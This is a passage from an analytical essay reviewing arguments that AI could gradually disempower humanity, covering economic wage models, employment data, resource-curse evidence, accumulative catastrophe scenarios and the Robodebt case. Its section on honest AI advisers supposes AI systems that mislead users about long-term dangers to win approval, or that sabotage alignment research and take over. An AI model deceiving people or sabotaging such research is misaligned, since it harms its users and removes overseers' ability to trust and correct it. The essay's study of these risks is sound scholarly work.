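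People lose control with every setting because the equation contains no training, hiring or reform, so capacity can never rise. It falls whenever people delegate anything, and the settings change only the speed. The result is therefore not the sign of robustness he takes it for. A more useful model would include a term for rebuilding skills and show when that term is too small to prevent the loss of control.

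The paper's historical evidence is also seriously flawed. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. The government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion can't have been 86% of the total. Even correct figures from before advanced AI could show only that governments neglect prevention after a crisis. The food safety example seems to me a believable way for votes to lose their influence, but the paper doesn't show how likely it is or that a determined government couldn't hire inspectors again.

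### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

The most difficult objection for Kulveit and colleagues comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. As Shulman had argued against Critch, honest AI advisers could warn them of a coming disaster. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement. AI could also help them negotiate. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

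David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, has argued that even a perfectly aligned personal AI wouldn't protect its user, because ordinary competition would still produce a race to the bottom. The board in Critch's reply to Christiano, for example, ignored its system's warning because it would have fallen behind its competitors if it had slowed down alone. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI systems, and the company's share price collapses because the AI had a better strategy. Honest advice makes little difference to such boards unless their competitors agree to change course too.

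This argument is more persuasive the more competitors there are. Two presidents and five chief executives could probably reach an agreement if their lives depended on it. Thousands of companies in dozens of countries would find it harder, though governments could impose rules on them.

The critic also wrote the strongest version of the opposing case, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully honest or loyal either. Many people come to prefer systems that play down long-term dangers, much as users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Some customers still want the truth and some firms sell it to them, but everyone else treats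 their warnings as an attack. Even these cautious customers have to invest through flawed AI systems to keep their share of the economy, and there are fewer of them every year.

This story needs AI that is good enough to win people's trust but still misleads them, and the critic doubts that this could last. Like Shulman, the critic expects people to use AI to improve alignment, with millions of systems each thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than a human. Fairly well-aligned systems would make progress, and systems that sabotaged the research would bring about an ordinary AI takeover. But the critic also allows that the systems might do whatever earns approval, without either helping or plotting. People would then struggle to tell good alignment research from bad, as in Christiano's scenario.

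Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An intent-aligned system, which does what its user intends, will help a company replace its staff or lobby against a tax. If "aligned" means that AI protects the interests of all humanity, aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment almost by definition. But very few companies are likely to pay for a system that puts strangers' interests ahead of their own.

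The objection is a much stronger reason to think the powerful would be safe than to think everyone else would be. The critic agrees that states might stop caring about citizens whose work they no longer need, even if no one deliberately seizes power. If a few hundred people kept control, they would want breathable air, which makes extinction less likely. But someone with no wages, no shares and an ineffective vote would still depend on the goodwill of those in control.

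### Is handing over control always a loss?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects to treating every decision that people delegate to AI as a step towards disaster. People are often selfish and incompetent, and the critic compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. If AI were wiser and really wanted what was best for people, refusing its help could be a terrible mistake.

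A reader of Millidge's essay goes further and argues that peaceful disempowerment needn't be bad, even if AI systems end up with most of the world's wealth. In this reader's view, AI agents could deserve to inherit the future as much as human children do, and people who held on to power at the agents' expense would be like aristocrats trying to stop the Industrial Revolution.

80,000 Hours accepts that some of these futures could be close to a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose AI successors it considered worthy. It worries that people could hand over control without meaning to, in a way few of them would approve of. For example, they might leave the world to machines with no conscious experiences. So even someone willing to be replaced by worthy successors has a reason to keep enough control to find out whether the AIs are worthy.

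### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement. Governments could record AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They could also measure how much popular culture people still make, and how complicated new laws are, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand those laws. Any of these measures could become misleading if someone were rewarded for improving it, but they would at least give an early warning.

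A second group of measures would limit AI directly. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI profits to pay for human work in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues regard these mostly as ways to gain time. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may lose influence to one that doesn't.

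"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes making people more effective through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. These delegates are close to the honest adviser that the paper's critics have in mind, so the two sides could work on them together. More democracy wouldn't necessarily help, since a state that followed public opinion more closely would also be more exposed to manipulation of that opinion.

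The most ambitious proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human ends. This research has barely begun and does not yet have much of a method. The paper acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The critic instead suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a slow danger gives people time to see what is going wrong, and by then they should have much better AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable for problems that can still be solved later, but it would be a mistake for those that can't. A law against AI systems owning property is far easier to pass while they own nothing, and workers can bargain for a share of the new companies only while the old ones still need them.

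## Whether economies and states still need people

Workers can bargain with employers and governments as long as both need their labour. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that AI will end this need. Economists have begun to model how wages would change if it did, and others have looked for early signs of this in employment records.

### Why wages might rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks, such as adding up a column of numbers or noticing that a student looks confused. It ranks these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In this model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. That limit rises as computers improve.

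Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Suppose a restaurant buys a dishwashing machine. The restaurant can now serve more diners, so it needs more cooking, and cooks' wages go up. But the people who used to wash dishes need other work. If cooking is the only job left, they compete with the cooks and push wages down.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to a hypothetical economy with a fixed stock of ten machines per worker. When a machine is capable of a task, it does it exactly as well as a person. Wages are scaled so that the wage without automation is 1. Tasks are hard to substitute for each other (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5).

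| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple by the time machines can do 70% of tasks, then fall by more than three-quarters, reaching their lowest point before machines can do everything. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, the remaining tasks are too few to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do and earn only what a machine would earn for it.

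More machines would postpone the fall in wages, because people would stay scarce for longer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. In their simulations, long-run wages depend on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. If it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. If it shrinks by 15% a year, output grows by 18% a year but wages by only 6%, so workers get richer while their share of income falls. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages eventually drop to their lowest level and stay there.

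People stay ahead of automation only if some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh doubt that this is guaranteed, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long list of difficult ones. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

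Many economists would object that technology has always created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old tasks. Someone who writes instructions for a chatbot, for example, decides what she wants, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If they are right, a machine that can do every basic task can also do any job people invent later.

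Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. When 10% of income in the model goes to owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation, and people lose their scarcity value after about 25. This somewhat supports the fear that competition for land and energy could hurt people who live on wages.

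The simulations illustrate a mechanism but don't forecast dates. They assume a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the machines. That household gets much richer when wages collapse because it collects the profits, but a real family with no savings would not.

### What people could still earn

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a world in which AI can do all valuable work but computing power is still limited. In that world, a person's labour is worth the computing power it saves. If AI would need computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods to do an hour of a translator's work, an employer has reason to pay her up to $30 for that hour. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, but it doesn't rise as the economy adds more computers.

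Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but these jobs pay less than the computing power needed to do them would cost, since otherwise someone would automate them.

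Labour's share of income then tends towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that this could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, the world's 8 billion brains still have far more capacity than its computers, but if computers reached 10⁵⁴, brains would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

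Yet he also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the economy is efficient and they choose not to, they must be earning at least as much as they would in such a zone.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two papers use different starting points. In the table, the wage begins at 1, rises to 4.7 and returns to 1. Restrepo guarantees only that wages won't end up below the first of these numbers, because he compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. The guarantee would still hold if workers lost most of a wage that automation had raised. It also applies only to the total across workers, so some could lose everything if others gained enough.

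The zone would need land and energy too, and would have to compete with the AI economy to buy them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both.

How people experience automation depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and people move gradually to other work. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can automate part of a profession's work at once. Radiologists, for example, might earn unusually high wages for years because only they can read difficult scans, then lose that premium within months.

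Restrepo's title refers to a loss of purpose. He thinks work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. Today, he writes, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," but in his model of the future, the same change would barely affect output. People would also have less bargaining power, since they might earn comfortable wages and still be unable to win anything by threatening to strike.

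### A smaller share of a larger economy

Labour's share of income and the amount workers earn can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country produces $80,000 per person and pays 60% of it, or $48,000 per person, to workers. If the labour share falls to 20%, output must triple to $240,000 per person for workers to receive the same amount on average. Tripling takes about 55 years at 2% annual growth, and less than seven at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios.

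If workers' share of output falls over ten years while output grows at 2% a year, they end up with about $19,500 per person, compared with about $84,000 if output grows at 18%. So we can't tell from a falling share alone whether workers are poorer. We can infer more about their influence, since a government that collects most of its revenue from profits has less to fear from a strike, whether wages are high or low.

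Korinek and Suh describe a future in which a shrinking group of people with rare skills earn ever more while automation devalues everyone else's work. Average pay could hold steady throughout, which would hide the losses.

Official statistics show a modest decline in labour's share of output so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the period before 2000. Figures for the whole economy can differ by several points, partly because statisticians have to decide how much of self-employed people's income is pay and how much is profit. The International Labour Organization estimates that the worldwide share fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

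Most of the decline in the American labour share happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before companies had chatbots. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. A further fall could have any of these causes, so it wouldn't by itself show that AI is replacing people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing people, beginners may be among the first to notice, because employers often give them routine work with written procedures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and finds no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

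Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of five occupation groups, which include software development, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

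Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which workers leave their jobs, including through layoffs, has fallen since 2022, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Pay has changed much less than employment. Based on data about how people use Claude, young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work and mostly held steady or grew where AI mostly helps someone do it, though later data on Claude's use give a less clear result.

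Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. Some of those differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. It also shrinks when the researchers adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. In one version of the analysis, young workers' employment growth is 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After the adjustment it is 9 points lower, and that difference is only weakly significant. Education could be the real explanation, or it could be part of how AI has its effect, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

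### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that earlier studies may have confused the effects of AI with those of remote work. A programmer who works from home can't easily watch an experienced colleague work, and her manager can't easily tell whether she is stuck. That makes beginners slower to train and riskier to hire. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

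A study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who are junior, about 5 percentage points between occupations with low and high exposure. When the calculation includes both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

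The timing also fits this explanation. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Economists at the New York Fed also note that youth unemployment rose before AI spread quickly. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

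Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Accounting for remote work only reduced the gap they had found from 18 points to about 15. Both results could be correct, because Brynjolfsson's team counts young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler count juniors among new hires. The gap in the payroll records, which run to mid-2026, also kept widening after the period that Lambert and Schindler cover. Remote work doesn't obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where AI does the work itself. But neither study is a clean experiment, and AI and remote work may both matter.

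Lambert and Schindler regard their answer as good news, because companies could learn to train remote beginners better. They don't rule out large effects from AI. Their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Newer results from the United States and Europe

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should rise most visibly in summer, when many start looking for jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined US survey data for June, July and August 2026. It found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed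 no increase that summer either.

This is compatible with the payroll results. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer might become a teacher or wait tables, and she would count as employed in both sets of data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's total employment in their sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses.

European studies disagree in a similar way. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports a November 2026 analysis by Germany's ifo Institute. After the third quarter of 2022, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. The institute warns that an ageing population and longer periods of study may explain part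 of the drop. *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) discusses a study by Bertheau and four co-authors, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed.

Eurofound, an EU agency, reached a more reassuring conclusion in September 2026. According to Infobae, the agency studied people aged 15 to 29 in all 27 member states and sorted occupations by how much workers actually use AI. Hiring slowed after 2022, but by similar proportions for young and older workers. The share of newly hired young people going into occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. The wider age range may hide losses among people in their early twenties, and the occupations with heavy AI use may be ones where AI helps workers instead of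 replacing them.

### What these data can show about more capable AI

We can use today's employment figures to check whether companies have begun to replace some workers with current AI, but not to determine whether much more capable systems would replace nearly everyone. In the table above, wages keep rising until machines can do about 70% of tasks, so good wages now wouldn't rule out a later collapse. A fall in junior hiring wouldn't confirm one either, because companies could settle at a lower level of recruitment while young people found other careers, as they did when earlier machines took over clerical work.

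If experienced workers began to lose ground in the occupations where AI does the work itself, that would suggest that experience protects them only temporarily. If most people who lost their jobs to AI found new work at similar pay, that would show that the economy still had valuable tasks for them.

Workers' bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace, not just on how many are employed. A few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a country's aircraft because nobody else can do their job. A port with automated cranes can keep operating through a strike by its crane drivers, even if it still employs hundreds of them. Labour-share and payroll figures don't measure this power directly. To do that, researchers would have to record how much output a company loses when its staff stop work, and whether that loss shrinks as the company adopts AI.

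### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to governments. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and then lay off more senior staff in waves, a process they call pyramid replacement. Recent data look somewhat like the first stage but not the second, since people in jobs exposed to AI haven't become more likely to leave them.

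Drago and Laine base their main argument on a comparison between AI and oil. If a government spends $150,000 on a girl's education and she later pays $400,000 more in tax than she would have without it, the government has a financial reason to educate her as well as a moral one. A government that lives on oil royalties gets its money whether or not it educates her. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn most of their income from AI to lose interest in schools, jobs and other investments in ordinary people for the same reason.

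The comparison relies on the *resource curse*, the idea that countries rich in natural resources often do worse than others. The economist Paul Krugman traces the term to Richard Auty in 1993 and calls the idea familiar but controversial. It was originally about economic growth, which can suffer when a booming oil industry crowds out other industries. Drago and Laine's argument requires a political version, in which rulers who don't depend on their citizens stop serving them.

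Dependence on labour gives people power only if they can withhold it. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* contrasts Spain's American colonies, where gold and sugar encouraged oligarchy and rigid social classes, with the future United States, which had little gold and had to encourage private business. But sugar plantations needed many workers. The owners relied on enslaved people, and needing their labour didn't make the owners treat them well.

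### Does oil make governments less democratic?

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the political version in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East.

Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends their money. Oil money can also pay for larger security forces. And a country can grow rich on oil without its people moving into the educated, specialised jobs where workers can organise more easily. Each explanation has a plausible counterpart in an economy that runs on AI. The third parallel is especially close, because AI might remove such jobs where they already exist.

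Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this work in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil does, since the countries differ in many other ways and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without it. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries generally didn't become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

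Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the oil industry had changed in the middle of the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing for this change, and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980.

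This reply makes the evidence more relevant to AI, because it suggests that political effects depend on who collects the profits. If a few private companies kept most of the income from AI, governments would be in roughly the same position as those of oil countries before the 1970s, and the companies, rather than the governments, would no longer need the public. If governments owned or heavily taxed the AI industry, they could become more independent of their citizens.

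Oil seems mostly to help existing autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns rich, established democracies into dictatorships. If AI revenue has the same effect, it would endanger political reform in authoritarian countries more than elections in countries such as Canada.

### Norway and the Gulf states

Norway is the most familiar exception to the resource curse. When it found a large oilfield in 1969, it had been a democracy for generations and had capable courts and civil servants. The state takes most of the oil profits and puts them into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule politicians adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more of the fund each year than its expected real return, now estimated at about 3%. Norwegians have some of the best public services in the world.

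Norway shows that a democratic state can receive a huge income from something other than its people's work and still serve them well. But Norway has always needed its people. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, their taxes pay for much of what the government does, and their unions can shut down the oilfields. Norway's oil fund also earns its money from companies that employ people and sell to them. Norway is good evidence that institutions matter, but not that they would survive if human labour lost nearly all its value.

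Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to the situation Drago and Laine describe. Their citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. The economy would stop without them, yet many low-paid migrants have few rights because they can't vote or easily form unions, and employers can usually replace them with other workers from abroad. The state treats citizens better even though it needs their labour less, which fits poorly with a theory that ties good treatment to economic usefulness. However, the rulers do need citizens' loyalty, and they can buy it with oil money because there are so few citizens.

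Even the richest oil state needs soldiers and officials, and a ruler who stops paying the army may lose power within weeks. AI could reduce a government's need for soldiers and officials as well as for taxpayers. Oil states provide no evidence about how a government would treat its citizens if it needed neither their taxes nor their obedience.

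## Accumulating harms and society's power to reverse them

A society could collapse even while its government and companies still needed everyone's work. Kasirzadeh describes how this might happen if AI did many separate kinds of damage faster than people could repair it. Fraud, unemployment or surveillance alone wouldn't threaten civilisation, but together they might leave it too fragile to survive a shock it would once have withstood.

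She calls this the *accumulative* hypothesis and contrasts it with the *decisive* hypothesis behind stories like Bostrom's paperclip machine. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes all the disruption and reaches almost every part of society, and nothing can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many lesser AI systems each damage the institutions around them, and the damage spreads and combines. Engineers might prevent a decisive catastrophe by controlling one system, but that wouldn't be enough to prevent an accumulative one.

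### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, which she names MISTER after the initials of its harms:

- *Manipulation*: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fake videos make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- *Insecurity*: criminals take over household devices such as fridges and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
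- *Surveillance and erosion of trust*: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.
- *Economic destabilisation*: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
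- *Rights infringement*: AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, often without giving a reason.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Automated trading has already made financial markets unstable, and now they crash and people riot. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

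The harms make each other worse even though nobody coordinates them. During a blackout caused by a cyberattack, for example, a government might ask people to stay at home and save electricity for hospitals. If people have learned to ignore such messages after years of fake announcements, more of them will die in the blackout, although those who made the fakes had nothing to do with the cyberattack.

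### How small harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh bases her argument on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A disturbance starts in one place and grows as it spreads along the connections between institutions. Beyond some threshold, the whole system changes suddenly. She also expects society to become worse at correcting itself as the damage builds up.

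She gives no equations, but a made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a society's resilience runs from 0, meaning collapse, to 100. AI-related harms remove 6 points a year, and people can restore up to 8% of the current level each year. At 100, they can restore 8 points, which is more than they lose. At 75, they can restore exactly 6. Below 75, they can't restore all 6, so resilience falls by a larger amount each year.

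| Harm per year | Repair rate | Resilience just after a shock | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 8% | 80 | Full recovery in about 21 years |
| 6 points | 8% | 70 | Collapse in about 35 years |
| 7 points | 8% | 80 | Collapse in about 32 years |
| 7 points | 10% | 80 | Full recovery in about 12 years |

If the annual harm rises from 6 points to 7, nobody notices in a normal year, because people can still repair all of it. But a shock that lowers resilience to 80 now leads to collapse instead of recovery, which is essentially what Kasirzadeh fears. In the last row, a slightly faster repair rate prevents the collapse despite the extra harm. AI might speed up the repairs, as Shulman argued against Christiano.

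### Which links have evidence behind them

Kasirzadeh gives stronger evidence for the separate harms than for how they combine. She cites the phone hacking of opposition politicians in Greece, the Polish government's use of spyware against civil society, and a pharmaceutical company's research into whether machine learning could help design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. Harm has also spread between connected systems before. One failed power station can overload others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.

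She has less evidence that AI makes whole societies less resilient. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, offers some support from agriculture. It quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too heavily on any one technology reduces resilience and recommends using a variety of crops and techniques. If every farm in a region followed the same AI system's planting advice, one mistake could ruin the entire harvest.

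The figures for jobs and wealth in 2040 are part of a hypothetical scenario, not forecasts. Kasirzadeh assumes that the harms mostly reinforce each other. But a wave of fraud might lead banks to improve their security, which would make a later cyberattack less damaging.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those connections also helped people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and companies in several countries had vaccines within a year. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, it does little to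 show that the world couldn't recover from one.

Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need to simulate the process, identify its thresholds and find a way to estimate its probability. She sees no inherent reason to think it is less plausible than a decisive catastrophe. This is a modest claim, since she doesn't estimate the probability of either. Meanwhile, she wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Such monitoring would be useful even if the harms never led to collapse.

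### Jedlička's missing opposition

Jedlička argued in August 2026 that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out corrective feedback because they treat technology as the force that drives history. He thinks they reduce people to onlookers who neither fight over what is happening nor think much about it. He proposes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

People interpret events before they respond to them, and they act on what they believe. If enough customers think their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even when bad management was the cause.

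Beliefs matter most when they lead people to act together. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. But many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička imagines AI's opponents facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI's continued growth.

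Institutions can also lead to different outcomes in different countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both its companies and public debate much more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would disempower people everywhere in the same way. Early decisions can last for generations, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846. A decision to release AI models openly or keep them private could have similarly lasting effects.

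People may form emotional bonds with AI or rebel against it. Jedlička describes a study in which children became attached to home robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak. Someone who grew up with such a robot might later defend AI companies. Another person might resent a system that kept telling her what to do. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for this urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened.

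Some of these mechanisms wouldn't slow a decline. Attachment could make people unwilling to switch off a harmful system, and an early mistake could become as hard to undo as the choice of a railway gauge. Jedlička's list is stronger evidence that different outcomes are possible than that a safe one would follow.

### A crisis before the technology arrives

*Technological singularity* often refers to the moment when AI can improve itself so quickly that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička coins *social singularity* for a break in social life caused by people expecting that moment. He applies it only to reactions strong enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed law wouldn't count.

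For example, suppose most people in a country become convinced that AI will take their jobs within five years. Students abandon their courses, unions call a general strike, and a frightened government seizes the country's data centres. Fear has transformed the country's politics even though no AI system can yet do most people's jobs. If the government then stops AI research, people's belief in the prediction will have kept it from coming true.

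Jedlička's strongest reply to the argument for gradual disempowerment concerns timing. People lose bargaining power only once AI can replace them, so if they rebel while companies still need workers and the army still needs soldiers, they do so with their full bargaining power.

But he doesn't claim that people who revolted would win. A government that crushed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, or people might ignore the warnings. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Societies have often escaped technological traps so far, but AI might be the first one they couldn't escape. He warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who survived it.

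### How the criticised authors could answer

Jedlička is wrong that Kasirzadeh leaves out corrective feedback entirely. The line representing her scenario zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and in a footnote she discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, but in that example governments respond with more surveillance, and democracy grows weaker. She never explains why corrective feedback should keep failing.

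Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer, because their six-step argument is largely about how resistance could lose its force. They explain how AI might weaken boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution.

They could also question Jedlička's precedents. The Luddites lost even though factories still needed human workers, partly because the government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later generations of workers won higher pay and shorter hours, but in industries that couldn't run without them. We can't infer from these victories whether people could win once machines no longer needed operators.

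No society has faced that situation, so we can't test either side directly. But governments have automated decisions that did serious harm, and official inquiries have recorded how people tried to stop them.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the scheme was part of a package meant to save 1.5 billion Australian dollars over five years.

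The scheme relied on *income averaging*. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the $26,000 on her tax record over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported no income. She receives a debt notice even though she reported her income correctly.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

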